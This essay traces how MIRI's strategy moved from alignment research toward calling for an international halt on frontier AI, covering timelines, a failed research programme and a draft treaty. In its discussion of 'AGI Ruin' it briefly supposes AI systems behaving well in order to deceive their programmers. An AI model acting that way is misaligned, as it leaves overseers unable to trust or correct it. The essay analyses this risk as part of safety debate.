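Few people in 2011 believed advanced AI was near, so few had to decide how to respond. MIRI's staff began to believe it in 2017. MIRI had committed itself to research, and the plans it published every year or two show how shorter timelines affected its strategy. The effect was surprisingly small for six years. MIRI changed what it studied and whom it worked with, but it did not make an international halt to advanced AI development its main aim until 2023.

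According to *A Transcription of the TED Talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky told his audience that year that he had tried to start the work early "so we'd be in less of a drastic rush later", and added, "I consider myself to have failed." This reason for doing research first doesn't depend on AI arriving late, since an early start helps whenever it comes. His wild guess about timing was that something smarter than humanity would follow zero to two more breakthroughs as large as the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models.

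### Shorter timelines, same strategy

By April 2017, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff had concluded that shorter timelines were more likely than they had thought. AI was attracting more money and talent, its leading groups showed clearer signs of profit, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory openly aimed at general AI. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had also gone from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the strongest within a few months. The staff were struck by how few new ideas this had taken, and lowered their estimate of how many breakthroughs AI would need to rival humans at other tasks.

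On average, research staff thought AGI was moderately more likely to arrive before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, but they still saw a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built it by then. Yudkowsky's median in 2013 had been about 2035, so his colleagues were probably only moving closer to his view.

Research remained MIRI's top priority. Staff reasoned that if AGI came soon, few important new organisations would have time to enter the field, so they put more effort into relations with existing ones, such as DeepMind and OpenAI. They also favoured research that could produce results sooner and that assumed AGI would look something like current machine learning. They stopped publishing their newest work, partly because it might bring AGI slightly nearer and leave less time for alignment research, the newer name for work on making an AI pursue the goals people intend.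 Wei Dai had raised that worry about MIRI's mathematics several years earlier, and MIRI began to act on it when it expected to have less time.

MIRI had already started to hedge. Its first research agenda, which Soares and Fallenstein set out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, covered the general theory of reliable agents. In 2016, the year after Nate Soares became executive director, MIRI added a second agenda, on advanced machine-learning systems. A commenter on *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* who evidently knew that work well explained that it assumed a fairly pessimistic scenario, in which there might not be much time before AGI and the technology might not be much more principled than deep learning already was. This is close to the hedge that Cotton-Barratt had recommended in 2015.

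The 2017 update also included a record of research progress compared with predictions, which was not available in 2013. MIRI scored each year's largest result in five areas from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress).

| Research area | 2015: predicted, actual | 2016: predicted, actual | 2017: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction (reasoning about unproved mathematics, and about a world that contains the reasoner) | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2 |
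| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection (trusting a successor smarter than oneself) | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance (designs that let people correct mistakes) | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1 |
| Value specification (telling an AI what to value) | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |

Five of the ten checkable predictions were exactly right, two were too low and three were too high. That is a decent record for basic research, but all three that were too high were in error tolerance and value specification, the areas most relevant to handling an AI with the wrong goals. The scores are MIRI's grades for its own work, and they measure a year's progress, not how much work remained, so they can't be used to estimate S, the research time. They do suggest that by 2017 the mathematics of reasoning was advancing faster than the research that would have to protect people.

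Eighteen months later, MIRI was both more worried and more hopeful. "Haste is essential", Soares wrote in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018). He and his colleagues were quite uncertain how much time they had, but many were alarmed by how fast machine learning had recently advanced. Their goal was what he called deconfusion, which meant being able to think about alignment without constantly talking nonsense. He thought it "very possible" that they could get far enough in time to pass their understanding on to whoever built AGI.

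In the new programme, MIRI looked for a different foundation for optimisation to replace gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks through many small adjustments. It wanted one that people could understand and steer from the outset, as Yudkowsky had urged in 2013. The researchers also thought they had found a way around the serial problem. Soares wrote that only a rare kind of mathematician could speed up the earlier work, whereas good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new directions. If that was right, more funding could speed up the research.

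Soares used historical examples to show that a field takes off once someone makes its intuitions precise. Michael Faraday understood electromagnetism intuitively and filled hundreds of pages with notes before James Clerk Maxwell put it into equations. Archimedes did useful work in calculus thousands of years before it could be taught. These examples also show how long that process can take, which makes them less encouraging than Soares intended, since he was writing under a deadline that alarmed him.

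In the 2018 update, Anna Salamon, by then a member of MIRI's board, described MIRI as a group that worked by itself on basic concepts and left politics and outreach mostly to others. She was defending this approach, and wrote that without the idea of deconfusion, most of MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

### Too slow for the deadline

In December 2020 Soares reported that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He couldn't tell whether they had carried it out badly, whether the subject was just very hard, or whether the theory was flawed. He wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that they had lost hope partly because progress was too slow, given when AGI might arrive and how difficult alignment looked. In his view, a project that moves slowly enough is worth abandoning for one with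 a real chance of shaping the first AGI systems.

Soares made the comparison between S and T that nobody had written down in the early 2010s, but he put no numbers on either side. His conclusion follows from the comparison only if a faster project exists, and he didn't claim to have found one. MIRI considered housing several different approaches, committing to a new approach after a period of exploration, or applying old insights to other work. It did not list a halt to AI development as an option. By the end of 2020, MIRI believed that it had little time and that its best research had failed, and it responded by looking for better research.

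It is unclear how much can be learned from the failure about alignment research in general. A MIRI employee, replying to questions under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called a research push that he dated to 2020 and 2021, apparently the same programme, "absolutely the right bet", though he said it produced "(essentially) nothing". He thought the older agent-foundations work had been a clear success that had shaped how others discuss agency. Speculative scientific projects commonly fail after three or four years, and one failure doesn't show that the whole problem needs fifty years.

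MIRI's spending rose from $1.75 million in 2016 to slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, some of which went on moving staff out of the city during the pandemic, but the extra money didn't rescue the project. If the work was as serial as Yudkowsky had said in 2013, a larger budget would be expected to achieve little. The same would be true if the central idea was wrong, so the spending is weak evidence for either view. Soares added that MIRI's research leaders were also quite pessimistic about most other alignment proposals, and had been before their own programme failed. This pessimism mattered more to MIRI's later choices.

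### A hundred years and unlimited retries

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky listed reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, but he explicitly denied that alignment is impossible. He wrote that if people got hold of a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, because the methods that work in practice would turn out to be simple. He thought people could find those methods themselves if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

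Yudkowsky thought people would have neither unlimited time to solve alignment nor more than one attempt. They would have to succeed on what he called the first critical try, because an unaligned system at a dangerous level of intelligence would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. He regarded either constraint alone as a terrible challenge by historical standards, so even unlimited time would not make alignment easy if people had only one attempt.

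This goes further than the race between S and T, in which the research finishes and someone uses it. If people can't tell whether the research is good enough until they switch on a dangerous machine, they can't know beforehand that S is over. Yudkowsky expected many problems to stay hidden until then, and guessed that about half of the alignment problems of a superintelligence would first appear naturally only after systems had begun to behave well in order to deceive their programmers. On this view, a median date of 2080 would have made the research-first strategy more likely to succeed, but the early writers would still have been wrong to think of time as its main requirement.

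Surprisingly, given his pessimism about research, Yudkowsky repeated the old argument against a halt. He said people couldn't "just" decide not to build AGI, because suitable chips were everywhere and researchers kept publishing better algorithms. Two years after the leading group became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If all the powerful actors refrained together, they would only delay the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely everywhere on Earth.

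### The turn to a halt

Less than a year later, in March 2023, Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, backed by an enforceable international agreement. MIRI changed its priorities the same year and explained the change in January 2024. Its first priority became getting the major governments to agree to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood the problem far better and could keep such systems out of careless or malicious hands. Its second was communicating with the public and policymakers in support of that aim, and research came third.

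MIRI said it had waited because the obstacles to such an agreement were obvious and because, until recently, it had put much more hope in a solution through alignment. Since then, its hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time had fallen, and its success in talking to people outside the field had raised its hope of an agreement. Yudkowsky's article had been the most visited page on TIME's site for a week. The pioneering AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had spoken publicly about the danger. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had opened a forum in the US Senate by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

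Shorter timelines explain part of the change in strategy, though less of it than one might expect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some MIRI staff more than they had expected, and made it more plausible to them that someone could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances. But MIRI described this as a further update by people who "already had short timelines". In a fall 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median expected time to AGI was nine years and the mean was 14.6 years. One answer of 52 years raised the mean, and the majority said less than ten.

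To MIRI, its policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", and it preferred that work only because every other plan it knew of looked worse. In 2012 a LessWrong reader had defended Friendly AI research in almost the same way, as the least bad option. Once MIRI judged that research had become a worse option and politics a slightly better one, the same reasoning led it to the opposite strategy.

In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it wanted governments to halt frontier AI development "for a very long time". By December, MIRI (2024) thought an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research.

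### What the extra time is for

In 2013, the obvious thing to do during a halt would have been alignment research, and MIRI still funds some. In January 2024, it said that such work was unlikely to succeed in time unless policy gave the field longer. A halt would therefore be a way to give research the years that the original strategy had assumed it would have.

Soares and Yudkowsky wanted to use the halt differently. According to MIRI, both thought that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They wanted people to pursue human cognitive enhancement first, for instance by copying brains into computers, and then leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Regulators would also find this route easier to judge, since they would struggle to recognise when building a superintelligence had become safe. MIRI did not want the halt to last forever,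 and would regard it as an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence.

Several people who commented on the announcement saw problems with the dates. One thought brain copying was many decades away while extremely dangerous AI was probably only a few years off. A halt would therefore have to last for decades, and anyone who expected a shorter one should not count on achieving enhancement during it. Another applied the early-2010s argument for a head start to brain copying, and suggested building the research field at once so that trained people would be ready to use a pause that might be short or fragile.

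A third exchange was about whether a temporary pause could help at all. One commenter argued that if even uploaded and enhanced humans would be too dangerous to trust, then alignment looks hopeless and a temporary pause only delays disaster. The other person accepted this and wanted the pause to last indefinitely, or at least until the whole world agreed to proceed. People who support a halt can therefore disagree completely about what would end it, and the length of the halt they need depends more on that than on when they expect AGI.

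### Separating the causes

By 2023, AI timelines had shortened, MIRI's best research had failed, and the public had begun to listen to warnings about AI. MIRI's reasons for its strategy changed over its four strategy updates.

| Update | Shorter timelines | Disappointing research | A readier public or governments | Main priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | The main reason for changes | Not given | Not given | Research |
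| November 2018 | A reason for haste | Not given; hopeful | Not given | Research |
| December 2020 | The standard by which research was too slow | The main reason | Not given | Finding better research |
| January 2024 | A further update for some staff | A main reason | A main reason | An international halt |

The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of shorter timelines. Shorter timelines made MIRI hurry, become secretive and tilt its research towards machine learning, but they did not lead it to ask for a halt. Even after a research programme failed in 2020, MIRI did not ask for one. It did so only after it saw that people outside the field would listen. This agrees with what could be reconstructed for 2011, when the standard objection to a halt was that nobody could bring it about.

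The test has weaknesses. The change in dates in 2017 was small, and MIRI gave no dates in 2018 or 2020, so its timelines may have shortened most just when the public began to listen. The causes also overlap, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 led MIRI's staff to expect AGI sooner and made the danger easier for senators to imagine. Whether research is "too slow" also depends on when AGI is expected, since the same pace could be fast enough for AGI in 2080 but not in 2032.

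The median answer in MIRI's 2023 poll was nine years, or 2032. Yudkowsky's median a decade earlier was about 2035. The comparison is rough, since a group's median isn't one person's, and he was dating an intelligence explosion while the poll used a forecasting site's definition of AGI. Still, for someone who had agreed with Yudkowsky in 2013, the expected date had moved by only about three years. But ten of the 22 years had passed, and the research was far from finished. People who had shared Shulman's median of 2080 would have had to move their date almost half a century earlier to join the majority at MIRI.

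In the race model from earlier, either change alone makes research unlikely to finish first. With a median T of 22 years and a median S of 20, research had a 54% chance of finishing first. Cutting the median T to nine years, with S unchanged, lowers this to 19%. Raising the median S to 40 years, with T unchanged, lowers it to 25%. With both changes, the chance is about 5%. The values for S are still invented, so the figures can't show which change mattered more to MIRI, but someone who had revised only one of the two estimates would already have had good reason to look for another plan.

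### Those who kept research first

Some of those who expected AGI soon continued to support research. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was one of MIRI's main funders, and its grants grew while MIRI's timelines shortened. Timelines Wiki lists $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and, in 2020, $7.7 million over two years. The largest grant came in the same year that Soares declared MIRI's main programme a failure. Muehlhauser's 2016 review for Open Philanthropy had given a wide range of dates for AGI, and funding more research is a reasonable response to that uncertainty. A funder that supports many approaches also has less reason than MIRI did to change its whole strategy when one of them fails.

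Some of the resistance came from inside MIRI. In a footnote to the January 2024 announcement, a dissenting staff member argued that research was MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and that it should hire more people to do experiments. They expected more from persuading decision-makers in AI laboratories and building a scientific consensus than from regulation over the next one to three years. Short timelines strengthen this argument, because if AGI is only a few years away, the people who will build it are already in their jobs, while governments may need most of that time to pass a law.

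An outside commenter made a harsher prediction, that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. MIRI would reply that the research wasn't going to work anyway. Whether that is true depends partly on how hard anyone had tried. *Nobody's on the Ball on AGI Alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted about seven researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team when the company had around 400 people, and found very little research that addressed the core difficulties and included a plan for solving them in less than five years.

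People can see the count of seven alignment researchers at one company as a reason to despair or to hire more. Optimists can argue that the progress of seven people shows almost nothing about how fast seven hundred could go. MIRI's leaders would answer that new people mostly join existing kinds of research, most of which avoid the hard part of the problem. The two sides disagree about whether the field lacked workers or ideas, and hiring more people would settle this only if some of them had better ideas.

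Many who still put research first were counting on AI to do part of it. Shulman and Karnofsky had hoped for this in 2013, and by 2020 the idea was shaping research. That year Evan Hubinger of MIRI compared eleven leading proposals for building safe advanced AI with something close to current methods. He judged each partly by whether it could compete with less careful approaches on training costs and performance. He also worked on AI safety via debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge answers they couldn't have checked alone. MIRI listed his papers in the same update in which it announced that its own programme had failed.

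Yudkowsky argued against this hope in *AGI Ruin*. He thought that once one group could build AGI, it would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", an action big enough to stop everyone else from building unaligned AGI. In his view, an AI too weak to be dangerous couldn't do that. If people can't solve the problem themselves, he argued, they would need a system that can work out things they can't, and they could not rely on its weakness to keep them safe.

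The argument is stronger against using AI to stop rival projects than against using it as a research assistant. People can accept the machine-checkable proofs Shulman wanted from an AI without trusting its goals. But much of alignment may be philosophical, as Wei Dai thought, and hard to check with proofs. Yudkowsky's point about deception also raises a difficulty, because the problems researchers can test a safe assistant on may not include those that matter once AIs are smarter.

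The dates matter through the length of the period when AIs are useful for safety research but not yet dangerous. In the race model, two years of greatly accelerated research added ten years of progress, but two months at the same speed would add less than one year. Someone who expects AGI in five years, and expects the last steps to be slow, can therefore be more hopeful than someone who expects it in fifteen.

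The heads of the leading companies have also acknowledged the danger without drawing MIRI's conclusion. In 2023 the chief executives of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI counted it as a sign that opinion was moving. But the statement contains no date or call to slow down, so someone who believed that companies should build AGI quickly while investing heavily in safety could comfortably have signed it.

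These changes in strategy are unnecessary for people who think AGI won't be so dangerous or is decades away, as the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert still did in 2026. Commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, several critics argued that its record gave little reason to trust its forecasts. They quoted Clara Collier's review in *Asterisk* of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Collier wrote that the book reached the same conclusions the two had held before deep learning, though the technology had completely changed. According to Collier, Yudkowsky had for years been highly sceptical of neural networks, which he has admitted was a mistake.

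The MIRI employee answering in that discussion thought the type of AI had never been essential to the argument. In the employee's view, any system powerful enough to do what people want would be very hard to make safe, and deep learning made this harder because its developers don't understand what they have made. This is a fair defence of the argument about danger, but a weaker defence of MIRI's record on timing and research. MIRI expected little from neural networks, so it had no reason to spend its early years on making them safe, and the programme that failed in 2020 was still an attempt to replace their foundations.

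### A deadline for the halt

MIRI's case for a halt rests more on a conditional claim than on a date. In May 2026 MIRI summarised it by saying that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. A person who thinks AGI is forty years away can accept that and support a ban. Perhaps one of MIRI's own researchers did, since one person in its 2023 poll said 52 years. The date determines how soon governments have to act, and MIRI now thinks that humans "appear close to" building AI that outperforms human experts in every domain.

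In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Governments would use legal bans and several kinds of verification to halt dangerous advances in AI capability until development could go ahead without the risks of misaligned AI, war and misuse. The bans would also cover research that made the agreement harder to verify. The halt could last decades, much longer than the waits that Bostrom's 2026 model usually favours.

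In the version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues judged that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI capability or development methods could weaken it. They didn't think the political will existed yet. The halt would therefore have to begin before such advances undermined it. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that as algorithms and chips improve, weaker groups with a smaller share of the world's computing power become able to build AGI, which helps explain the time limit. Inspectors can also watch a few enormous data centres more easily than many ordinary ones.

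If enforcement gets harder as AI improves, every year of waiting makes a later halt less likely to hold. This weakens any plan to do research now and turn to politics if the research fails. The plan was natural for people who expected advanced AI to take decades, because a halt looked as far out of reach in 2015 as in 2025, and waiting seemed to lose nothing. MIRI's suggestion of an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects if governments later decide to, is partly a response to this problem. Governments could build it before they agreed that they needed to use it.

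Time is also short for ordinary diplomacy. The treaty on CFCs took about ten years, and half of MIRI's researchers in 2023 expected AGI within nine. Goertzel's 2011 objection that China would not follow an American halt still applies to any treaty. MIRI responds with a memo, updated in October 2026, that collects official Chinese statements and remarks by prominent figures, which MIRI takes as showing that China has been consistently willing to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. But willingness to talk about governance is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to stop and to let foreign inspectors check.
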